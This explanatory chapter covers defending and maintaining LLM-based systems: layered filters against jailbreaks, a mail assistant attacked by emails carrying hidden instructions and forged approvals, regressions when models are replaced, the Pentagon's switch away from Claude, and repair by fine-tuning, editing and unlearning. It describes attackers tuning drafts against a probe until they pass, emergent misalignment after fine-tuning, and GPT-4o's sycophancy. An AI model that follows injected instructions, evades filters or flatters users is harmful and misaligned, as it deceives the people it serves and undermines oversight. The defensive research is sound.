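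Using a different kind of model as the checker may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making decisions and found that their errors were correlated. Anthropic had more success with a probe, a filter that reads different information from an external classifier. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

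Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a reason not to generalise from that result. They put seven safeguards around an older open model, Vicuna-7B, and could not show that any two of them failed on different requests. One safeguard, a probe, separated harmful from harmless prompts very well in ordinary conditions but stopped none of the attacks, because the attacker could check each draft against it and kept only drafts that scored as harmless. Anthropic's outside attackers had no such access to its probe. The seven safeguards together also refused 83 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with an estimate of 60 per cent from separate measurements.

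Only one of the seven, a guard model, resisted the main attack, letting 3 per cent through. When a different attack program rewrote the prompts, the same guard let 19 per cent through, even though the program used a thirtieth of the search effort. How well a combination of filters works therefore depends on the attacker as well as the filters, and a company has to attack the assembled system to measure it.

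### Choosing and placing a filter

The mail company has three obvious places for a filter:

| Place | What the filter reads | What it can catch | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail | The stranger's text | Hidden instructions in recognisable wording | Instructions in pieces that the assistant has to assemble |
| Document search | The mail and the search request | A search unrelated to the customer's question | A search that fits a dishonest question |
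| Outgoing mail | The mail and the draft reply | Confirmed bank details, promises about price | Whether a promise is true, if the filter cannot see the records |

A company that can run only one filter should put it on outgoing mail, where it can compare each draft with the email that prompted it and block the draft before it does any harm. The filter cannot verify that a colleague promised free delivery, but it can hold any reply confirming a promise until an employee has checked. Nobody reads an email while the assistant is writing it, so the mail server should wait until the filter has checked the complete text before sending anything. This avoids the fault that let 128 tokens through in Anthropic's prototype.

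A stranger's email can mislead both the assistant and the filter. The filter should therefore have no tools and return only "send" or "hold", and "send" should never override a fixed rule or add a permission. If the filter fails to respond, the server holds the reply. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the security firm Neural Trust, lists milder responses than blocking: removing the offending words, substituting a safe reply, or sending the message and alerting staff. Removing an account number from a draft is reasonable, but if the message contains a contract, an alert after it is sent comes too late to stop it.

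The company should choose a filter by how many attacks it catches that the existing checks miss, because its accuracy when tested alone is a poor guide. Yang added rules for cloud services that cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but the combined judges were already catching every additional case.

False alarms matter just as much, because attacks are rare. Suppose one mail in 1,000 is hostile, and a filter catches 95 per cent of attacks but also holds 0.38 per cent of harmless mails. Out of 100,000 mails, it holds 95 attacks and about 380 harmless mails, so four out of five alarms are false. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05 per cent, two out of three alarms would be real. The company has to set the threshold using its own mail, because Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a threshold chosen on one set of harmless prompts gave a different refusal rate on another.

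A filter that has stopped working produces no alarms, which looks the same as a quiet week. Staff can tell the difference by regularly sending test attacks, including new wordings, through the complete system. They need about 60 attacks without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that the filter misses fewer than 5 per cent of attacks like these. Other signs appear in the logs:

- One correspondent sends many slightly different mails whose scores creep down towards the threshold. He may be searching for a gap, and the server should limit how often he can try.
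- Another control catches what the filter passed, as when the finance department telephones a supplier and learns that the new bank details are false.
- Employees release almost every held reply within seconds. Either the threshold is too strict or they have stopped reading.
- The rate of alarms changes suddenly although the mail has not. The supplier may have changed the filter.

Yang ran into the last problem during the experiment. In 50 of 112 batches, the service used a different version of one judge than requested, and in 36 of those the only sign of the change was the model name in the log. The company should record that name with every verdict and repeat its test attacks whenever the name changes.

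Staff who use two filters can also look for shared errors without knowing the right answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts the contradictions that models share. If both filters pass a reply and also pass one that says the opposite, each has made at least one mistake. The count gives the minimum number of shared errors, because filters that are consistently wrong in the same way never contradict themselves.

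## Replacing one model with another

The company will have to replace the assistant's own model from time to time, because providers retire old models. Replacing a classical component, such as the password checker, can be routine.

A drop-in replacement is a component that engineers can put in another's place without changing anything else. It has to accept the same inputs, produce outputs that the rest of the system can use, and meet the same specification. Many language models share a programming interface, a common format for requests and answers, so engineers may only need to edit the model's name in a settings file to switch. But the interface fixes only the format, so a new model that answers mail may return a correctly formatted reply that quotes the wrong price.

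Much of what the company relies on is also missing from its specification. Yang and colleagues found that updates are more likely to break requirements that the prompt leaves out. Engineers have also fitted other parts of the system to the old model, such as the prompt's wording and the filter's threshold, and employees have learned which replies need a second look. The fixed rules at the action boundary carry over unchanged.

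### Counting what an upgrade breaks

Suppose the company tests both models on the same 1,000 mails. The old model handles 900 correctly and the new one 930.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 30 |

The new model fixes 70 cases but breaks 40 that used to work. Each of those 40 is a negative flip, a case that the old model got right and its replacement gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one gets wrong:

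Pr[new model wrong | old model right] = 40/900 ≈ 4.4%

The two scores alone do not determine this rate. With the same totals of 900 and 930, the new model might have made no new errors, or all 70 of its errors might have been on cases that the old model got right, which would make the rate 7.8 per cent. Negative flips can do more harm than long-standing errors because they occur where employees have stopped checking.

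Random variation can inflate the negative flip rate. If a model gets each case right in 90 per cent of runs, comparing two runs of the same model gives a rate of about 10 per cent.

### Three studies of upgrades

In July and August 2026, Xu and Wu (2026, *What Aggregate Scores Miss*) put 900 questions to three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only the model's name in the request. They asked every question 50 times to allow for random variation. They counted a question as reliably worse if the new model's success rate on it was at least 20 percentage points lower than the old model's and a statistical test showed that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. When they randomly shuffled the answers between the two models, the method found no reliable changes.

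| Upgrade | Questions | Change in average score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
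| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The last two columns give shares of all questions, so they are not negative flip rates. Even the upgrades that raised the average made the answers to some questions reliably worse.

Testing each model once would have given a poor picture of these changes. Xu and Wu found 202 reliable regressions, counting those in the direct upgrade from GPT-5.4 to Sol. In a single randomly chosen run of each model, the answer went from right to wrong for only 87 of the 202. Another 88 answers went from right to wrong on questions that had not become reliably worse.

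Most of Sol's decline in following instructions came from formatting. Its score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points under marking that ignored surface differences. A human reader might not mind such differences, but the mail filter is supposed to return "send" or "hold". If a new filter adds a sentence of explanation, the mail server may be unable to read the verdict. Sol also used 36 per cent more tokens than GPT-5.5 on these prompts, so an upgrade can change running costs too. Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which the models were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so an upgrade would probably cause fewer changes in an application with easier questions.

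A study from October tested a task closer to that of the company's filter, which also judges texts by written criteria. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage was to a search query, and compared the results with human grades. They kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model, using successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. One prompt asked directly for a grade. The other asked the model to rate how well the passage answered each question in a list, and the grade was derived from those ratings.

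Newer versions were not consistently better judges. With the direct prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8 to 35.6 per cent on one set of queries and from 60.3 to 38.7 per cent on another. Yu and colleagues say that the new model lost 28.0 per cent of its predecessor's correct grades. That figure must be a share of all grades, because losing 28 per cent of roughly 58 correct grades in every 100 would lower agreement by 16 points at most, and it fell by about 21. The new model therefore lost about 48 per cent of the grades its predecessor had right.

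With the list-of-questions prompt, the same upgrade improved agreement on both sets, although 11.5 per cent of all grades still went from right to wrong. So a company cannot judge an upgrade without testing it on the prompt it will use. Smaller upgrades introduced fewer new errors. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, only 2.3 per cent of all grades went from right to wrong with the direct prompt.

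If the company could tell which answers an upgrade was likely to break, it could send those cases to an employee or back to the old model. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for ways to predict these failures in updates of small open models. They tested the new model's confidence in its answer and several measures of how much the old and new models differed on the same text. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics. Comparing the models helped more often with harder mathematics and programming, but no signal was best on every type of task.

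Confidence was also less useful on one multiple-choice test when Sheng and Lu included questions that the old model had answered wrongly. Ranking questions by confidence placed a negative flip above another question in risk 59 to 63 per cent of the time, compared with 82 to 85 per cent when they considered only questions that the old model had answered correctly. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A company normally has to work with all questions, since it doesn't know in advance which answers are right.

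Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10 per cent of cases back to the old model. In one programming test, this caught 29.4 per cent of negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. Two other examples showed no clear gain, because going back to the old model also lost some of the new one's improvements. The signals require access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its model usually can't use them.

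All three studies measure accuracy, and Xu and Wu also measure format, but none tests whether a new model resists attacks as well as the old one did. A negative flip in security would be a hostile email whose instructions the old model resisted and the new one follows. Published attack success rates for successive Claude models have fallen in some tests, but an average rate does not show whether particular attacks have started to work. Rerunning the attacks that staff developed against the old model isn't enough either, because those attacks exploit the old model's weaknesses, and the new model may resist them all and have different weaknesses. Staff have to develop new attacks against the new model, with at least as much effort as they put into the old ones.

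### Replacement without notice

A provider can change a model's weights, safety policies or serving software without changing the name and address customers use. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a 2025 incident in which faults at Anthropic misrouted up to 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and corrupted some of its output. It also cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran exactly as returned fell from 52 to 10 per cent between March and June 2023. This measure is harsh because it counts working code as a failure if there are stray formatting marks around it, but those marks would also stop any program that ran the code automatically.

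Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models and ran each prompt three to five times. Some prompts covered security tasks, such as storing passwords or preventing SQL injection. Login and database functions stayed stable across versions, while structured output changed more. However, one database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect a silent update, but with so few runs it could have been chance.

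Compression can also produce a different model under the same name. To save memory, the operator of an open model can store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which rounds it to the nearest of 16 levels. Like the rounding differences between identical runs, this can reverse a filter's verdict when "send" and "hold" are almost equally probable, though average results over many cases may barely change. If the company tests the full model and then installs a compressed copy, it has not tested the component it is using.

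A company that rents an open model from a hosting service also has to trust the service to run the model it claims to run. A careless or dishonest service could run a compressed copy or a cheaper model instead. The model name in the log revealed most of the version changes Yang ran into, but it would not reveal a deliberate substitution, because the service writes the log entry.

Staff can check for a substitution by sending the same prompts many times to the service and to a copy known to be genuine. Suppose the genuine model begins its answer with a particular word in 50 runs out of 100, and the service's model does so in 70. If the two models were the same, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The comparison cannot show whether the cause is compression, a different model or a hidden change to the prompt. A service that can detect the test prompts could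 send only those to the genuine model, so the prompts should look like ordinary mail.

### Managing a replacement

The company should request a fixed, dated version of the model where the provider offers one, and record the version with every reply. If it runs an open model itself, it can store the weights with a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that will almost certainly change if the file does. A provider can still withdraw a fixed version. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe the experience of their employer, Tursio, which makes a search tool for business databases. OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting down the first model that Tursio used, GPT-4-32k, and three months' notice for the next, GPT-4.5-preview.

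Before a version expires, the company needs tests that reflect its own risks. Chishti and colleagues propose that customers write measurable requirements, group the tests by risk, and set up a compatibility gate, an automatic check that blocks an update if any group falls below its threshold. Scoring each group separately prevents better prose from hiding a new security flaw. In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95 per cent of its database tests, always produce valid formatting and never fail a security test.

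They chose the thresholds in their own trial by intuition, and they leave open how many runs a gate needs. The number matters a great deal, because 20 runs without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of almost 14 per cent. For the mail assistant, a gate might look like this:

| Risk | Test | Condition for switching |
|---|---|---|
| The server cannot read the model's output | 3,000 ordinary mails | No unreadable tool requests |
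| Wrong prices | 2,400 price questions | At most one wrong answer |
| Confirmed changes of bank details | Fresh attacks on both models, with equal effort | No higher success rate after 1, 10 or 100 attempts |
| Broken routine replies | 1,000 old mails with known answers, several runs each | Employees read every negative flip and find no leak or false promise |
| Too many held replies | Harmless mails answered by the new model | Employees can still review every reply that the filter holds |

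The last row is necessary because staff set the filter's threshold using the old model's drafts. They should also repeat their attacks on the assistant and filter together. If the new model comes from the filter's developer, the two may share more errors than the old pair did.

A model that passes the gate can run beside the old one on live mail. The server sends only the old model's replies and stores the new model's drafts for comparison. Employees need to read only the pairs that differ in something important, such as a price, a recipient or the document requested. Running both models roughly doubles the assistant's operating cost. If the new model belongs to a different provider, that provider also receives confidential mail before the company has decided to use the model.

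Some failures will come from a prompt that suited the old model. With the same prompts, Tursio's software passed all its tests using GPT-4-32k, 98 per cent using GPT-4.1 and 97.3 per cent using GPT-4.5-preview. Such losses can add up because one customer query triggers 33 model calls on average. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and inferred less. For example, when a customer asked for a trend "over time", it could leave out the command to sort the results.

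Tursio's staff rewrote the prompts to state explicitly what the old model had inferred, including the exact output format and what to return when there was nothing to extract. GPT-4.1 then passed every test. For later upgrades, they collected 110 questions based on customers' use. They run these on the new model, rewrite the prompts behind any failures and repeat until the model passes them all. They then run the older tests and add questions for anything that still breaks.

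Rewriting prompts until a set of tests passes may fit them too closely to those tests. The mail company should therefore also test the prompts on emails that the prompt writers never see. It should also attack the assistant again after the last rewrite, since a change that fixes the format may weaken a prohibition.

Finally, the company needs to be able to return to the old model. It can store that model's name, prompt and filter settings together so that staff can restore them in one step. But reverting to an older model because it is cheaper, or because customers complain, can introduce many errors. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, moving from Llama 3.1 back to Llama 3 turned 21.8 per cent of all grades from right to wrong, more than half of those that Llama 3.1 had got right. Once the provider shuts the old model down, the company can go back only to a model it has already tested elsewhere.

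### The Pentagon replaces Claude

The US Defense Department had to replace a model it relied on in classified systems. *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk at the end of February 2026 and gave the company six months to hand its services over to another provider. Anthropic wanted contract terms restricting uses associated with mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the department wanted the software available for "all lawful purposes" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

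Installing another model was easier than replacing what had been built around Claude. Air Force Times reported in March that Maven, a system made by the contractor Palantir for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Developers stood to lose agents they had made for sifting large amounts of data. Replacement systems also needed certification for military or classified networks. In the meantime, staff did some of Claude's work by hand in Excel.

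Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* put the swap itself at minutes. Other estimates were far longer, mostly because they covered different tasks:

| Who gave the estimate | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific American | Swapping the model on a classified network | Minutes |
| A contractor | Recertifying systems that ran on Anthropic's products | Months |
| Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security | Certifying a new system in place of an existing one | 12 to 18 months |
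| Hegseth | Handing over all services | Six months |

In September Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models, that Maven had moved months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. In early October, Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carried a BBC report that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The original target was the end of August, and *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems. The replacement took a little over seven months, longer than Hegseth had allowed but much less than Saunders had estimated, perhaps because the department gave it unusual priority.

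Belfiore (2026) reported in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* that Palantir's technology chief also said in October that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hindered operations. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. In March, however, a contractor had called Claude the best and said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Both officials had reason to present the change as a success, and users' preferences do not show how many tasks the new models get wrong that Claude got right.

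Those errors may be hard to notice at first. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people come to rely too much on machines, told Scientific American that she worried about the early stages of the switch. Experienced users had learned which of Claude's answers needed checking, and they might keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

Some officials and contractors had hoped to keep the option of returning to Claude in case the Pentagon relented on its blacklisting of Anthropic. A district judge ruled against the blacklisting in August, but *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the ruling left the department free to choose another supplier. In September, an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in a separate case (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, Federal Times, 2026).

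Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, and the department now uses several. This will make the next replacement quicker only if engineers keep each model's prompts, tests and certification up to date.

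## Repairing a flaw in a model

Replacing a whole model to remove a single fault is expensive. In ordinary software, a programmer would patch a few lines, and a reviewer could compare the two versions to see exactly what changed. Patches sometimes cause new faults, but the reviewer can start looking for them in the changed lines.

A change to a model's weights gives a reviewer no such starting point, because of the entanglement Zhu and colleagues described. For example, training the mail assistant to reject forged approvals might also make it reject genuine ones. Distributing a fix is easier, at least for providers that run their models on their own servers, because every customer gets it at once. People who have downloaded an open model may keep using the old version.

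### Changing anything changes everything

Years before language models became common, Sculley, Davydov and colleagues at Google (2014) warned in *Machine Learning* that machine-learning systems are quick to create but can be very costly to maintain, partly because of entanglement. A year later, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, they summed up entanglement as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the typical values of one input change and engineers retrain the model, the importance it gives to all the other inputs may change too. Adding an input, selecting different training data or adjusting a training setting can have the same effect.

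Some shortcuts make later repairs harder. Engineers may leave a faulty model alone and train a second model to correct its output, then a third to correct the second. Each added model depends on the mistakes of the one before it, so improving the first model can make the final result worse. Other programs may use a model's output without the model owner's knowledge. If the sales team builds a weekly report from the mail assistant's logged drafts, a repair that changes the drafts' wording could break the report.

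Sculley and colleagues drew on experience at Google and did not measure how often a change had such effects. "Everything" is an exaggeration, but engineers who change a model should still test much more than the behaviour they meant to change.

### Faults in systems with millions of users

For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020), researchers from Microsoft and the University of Washington developed attacks on deployed systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. Most research on attacks at the time studied one model in isolation. The paper doesn't name the systems or say how often the attacks succeeded, so readers have to take its observations on trust.

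Many of the faults they found came from ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. For example, one model might fail to reject an invalid input, and the next would then process something quite unlike its training data. Making each model more accurate would not have removed these faults. Programmers can patch such code in the usual way, so it is worth checking before changing a model.

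Security engineers normally reject invalid inputs, but for many of these systems nobody had a clear definition of a valid one. For example, a self-driving car should ignore an image of a stop sign projected onto a wall. Models built to detect fakes were unreliable, partly because they were trained on too few examples. A standard collection of faked voice recordings contained 18,000 utterances, compared with more than 65,000 in a collection for ordinary transcription.

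Updates were slow because downstream code depended on the old model's pattern of outputs. Suppose a program blocks an account when a model gives it a suspicion score above 0.8. If a retrained model generally gives higher scores, the program will block more accounts, even if the new model is better at identifying suspicious ones. Some systems also processed stored outputs, so engineers had to run both models side by side until the new one had produced enough data. Known security flaws could therefore persist for a long time.

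Evtimov and colleagues advised leaving the model unchanged and guarding it with separate defences, which engineers can update as soon as they learn of an attack. They also noticed that attackers rarely succeeded on the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the system. A system that stops responding after several suspicious inputs can therefore make an attack much harder.

Since 2020, language models have made some repairs easier and others harder. Developers can now change a model's behaviour in minutes by rewriting its prompt, which they could not do with an image classifier. But a company that rents a model often cannot retrain it, and valid input is even harder to define because a language model accepts any text. Later parts of a system still depend on the model's old outputs, as the mail filter's threshold does. The advice to guard the model from outside has worked better for fixed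 rules about actions than for learned filters.

### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. To repair the mail assistant, a developer might collect emails that fooled it, write a correct reply to each, and train the model on the pairs.

Such narrow training can change a model's behaviour well outside the trained task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security holes. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training answers contained secure code, or when the requests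 asked for insecure code for teaching purposes.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice did not cause misalignment. Further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code.

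This second repair may be less complete than it looks. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate rose tenfold, to 0.41 per cent, when the prompt also told it to format its answer as Python code. The effect was much larger when they mixed the two kinds of data in a single round of training. With 90 per cent insecure code, the rate was below 0.4 per cent on the standard questions but 25 per cent with the formatting instruction. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching version also gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when a prompt resembled the training requests.

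These results show the danger of a contaminated repair set. If staff took their "correct" replies from the assistant's own log, they might include some that an attacker had obtained by deception. The researchers used deliberately bad data, so the results do not mean that training on correct replies would corrupt the mail assistant. Tests after the repair should also imitate the format and subject of the training examples, since ordinary questions may miss the fault.

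### Editing a single fact

Weight editing is meant to work more like a software patch. It changes selected weights to make the model give a new answer to one question, such as who now runs a company, without changing its other answers. Published success rates were around 96 per cent, but *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested the methods under realistic conditions and found an average of 38.5 per cent on questions that the small model Llama 2 had previously got wrong.

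Most of the difference came from how earlier researchers had tested the edits. They supplied the correct preceding words at each step of the model's answer, so one mistake could not lead to another. They also cut off the answer at the length of the correct one. Without the cut-off, some models gave the right answer and then added something false. When Yang, Sun and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, the average success rate fell to about 10 per cent.

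Even an edited model that passes the usual tests may have lost an ability that nobody tested. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, changed 1,000 facts in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and then examined how it handled other facts. For each question, Anand gave the model a document and compared two possible answers:

M = log P(alternative answer) − log P(answer the model remembered)

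A positive M means that the model prefers the alternative. In a model that judges documents well, M should vary widely with the fact and the document. The gentlest kind of editing left the score on a standard multiple-choice test unchanged, but reduced the spread of M in response to false documents by 36 per cent. Random weight changes of similar size reduced it by only 2 per cent.

Editing a model can make an assistant less accurate when it answers from retrieved documents. Anand gave the model one correct, one outdated and one hostile document for each question, and its accuracy fell from 59.2 to 47.1 per cent after editing. Most real searches would be easier, so the usual loss may be smaller.

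Anand also found that reviewing such an edit piece by piece would not work. The editing method MEMIT changed five layers of the network. Applying the change to any one layer had almost no effect on the spread of M, but applying it to all five reduced the spread by 38 per cent. In three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tested, the model's general knowledge fell to the level of guessing, although the model still passed every test of the edited facts.

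Newer methods may do less damage. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that its method kept accuracy on three language tasks within 1 to 2 per cent of the original after 500 edits, while accuracy with two older methods fell almost to zero after 100. None of those tasks required the model to choose between conflicting documents, so they could not test for the harm that Anand measured.

### Unlearning

If a model has learned confidential contracts in training, its developer may want to remove them. The cleanest way is to train a new model without them, but for a large model this is very expensive. Unlearning aims for the same result by altering the existing model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define the goal as

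Unlearn(Train(D), F) ≈ Train(D without F)

Here D is all the training data and F the part to forget. The sign ≈ means that the two procedures produce models with nearly the same range of behaviour, allowing for chance in training. Many methods called unlearning aim instead to make the model refuse to discuss a subject, give confused answers or replace one fact with another. Yoon and colleagues point out that a blanket refusal can score very well on a test of forgetting even though the model still contains what it learned.

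Further training often restores material that a model has supposedly forgotten. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025), one unlearning method lowered a small model's accuracy on such material from 78.9 per cent to between 66 and 71 per cent, depending on the setting. One round of fine-tuning on the same material raised it to about 77 per cent. This test is easy for an attacker because it assumes the attacker already has the text. However, Xu and colleagues found that unrelated text could also restore the knowledge, though more slowly. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports rapid recovery after 75 training steps on a small part of the forgotten material.

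A stranger who can only send mail cannot fine-tune the assistant's model, but he can ask it indirect questions. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that for five methods, questions requiring several steps of reasoning usually recovered more of the removed material than direct questions did. The company might also restore the material by accident the next time it fine-tunes the model for another purpose.

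Unlearning can damage a model's answers to harmless questions. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), some methods teach the model to treat words from the forgotten material as triggers, so its answers get worse whenever those words appear in a question. A model that had unlearned a customer's contract might handle that customer's ordinary orders badly.

Some evidence suggests that forgetting can last. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a method called JensUn. A model treated with it correctly answered only 3 per cent of questions about the forgotten material, even after more training on other text. In a harder test, the researchers retrained the model on two of five forgotten topics. Accuracy on the other three rose to 5 per cent after 200 steps and 15 per cent after 1,000.

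The mail company's safest course is to keep contracts out of the training data or confine them to a separate expert that it can switch off. Neither unlearning nor switching off an expert affects contracts that the assistant retrieves through the document search.

### OpenAI withdraws an update

Rolling back to the previous model avoids further changes to the weights. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users and encouraged anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

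In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Sculley and colleagues had warned about this kind of interaction.

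The update had looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Safety tests focused on direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required before release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' doubts and released the update.

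OpenAI began the release on a Thursday and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the model's sycophancy was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, to reduce it. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable. Afterwards it added sycophancy tests and said that behavioural problems could now block a release even when the quantitative results were good.

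### Choosing a repair

The times in this table are rough estimates, apart from OpenAI's day-long rollback.

| Repair | Speed | Side effects | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or retraining | Days to months, including tests | May change any behaviour | New faults in unrelated tasks, or only when a prompt resembles the training data |
| Editing weights | Minutes to hours, plus tests | Damage grows with the number of edits | The answer is right in the test's wording but wrong in another, or the model trusts bad documents |
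| Unlearning | Hours to days, plus tests | Worse answers on related subjects | The material returns after more training or under indirect questions |
| Adding an outside rule or filter | Minutes for a rule, longer for a trained filter | Blocks some legitimate work | A reworded attack gets through, or users complain |
| Removing a function | Minutes | Everyone loses the function | The same action is still possible by another route |
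| Rolling back | Minutes to a day, if the old model is available | Loses the new model's improvements | Old faults return |

For an urgent security flaw, the company should usually start with the last three, because they are quick and staff can undo them if they cause trouble. When staff remove a function, though, they have to remove it completely. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Taking the mail-sending tool away from the assistant is safer than telling it not to use the tool.

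Changing the weights makes more sense when a fault, such as a tendency to misread customers' questions, appears in too many forms for a rule to describe. The changed model then needs the same tests as a replacement model.

### Sharing knowledge of flaws

Software engineers can look up known faults in the CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each one an identifier. Evtimov and colleagues proposed a similar database for machine learning, where developers would share inputs that had made their models fail. Others could add these inputs to their own training data and tests.

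A model's failures are harder to catalogue than a program's. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) therefore proposes recording "flaws", defined as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design, and using a formal process to decide which reports are valid. *FLARE-AI* (2026) explains that these decisions are difficult because models are probabilistic and have no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state. If an attack works in three runs out of 100, a developer who tries it once will probably see nothing wrong.

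Several databases now record problems with AI systems. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) distinguishes reports, which each document one occurrence, from vulnerabilities, which are recurring kinds of failure. Its 2026 release added 277 reports and extended its scope to whole applications and agents. One entry describes a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through the program GPT Academic. MITRE ATLAS classifies deliberate attacks, and the AI Incident Database collects failures of deployed systems. AVID also covers accidental faults and is meant to give enough detail for others to reproduce them.

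Flaw reporting remained fragmented, as Longpre and Appel (2025) argued in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. FLARE-AI, an open-source system released in 2026, is meant to send a single report to every developer, coordinator and database it concerns. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* says delivery was not yet fully active in the demonstration version. Reports can also go to the CERT Coordination Center, which can arrange disclosure and issue CVE identifiers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

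These systems can warn the mail company about a flaw in a tool it uses, but its staff still have to test any published jailbreak on their own assistant.

### Repairing the mail assistant

Suppose the finance department calls a supplier about new bank details and learns that they are false. The log shows that the mail assistant had already confirmed them to the attacker, whose email quoted a forged earlier message in which an employee seemed to approve the change. The outgoing filter did not block the assistant's reply.

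Staff first limit the damage by setting the mail server, within minutes, to hold every automatic reply about payments. They also search the log for similar emails. They save the attacker's email with the model version, prompt, retrieved documents and filter verdict so that they can replay the case without sending anything.

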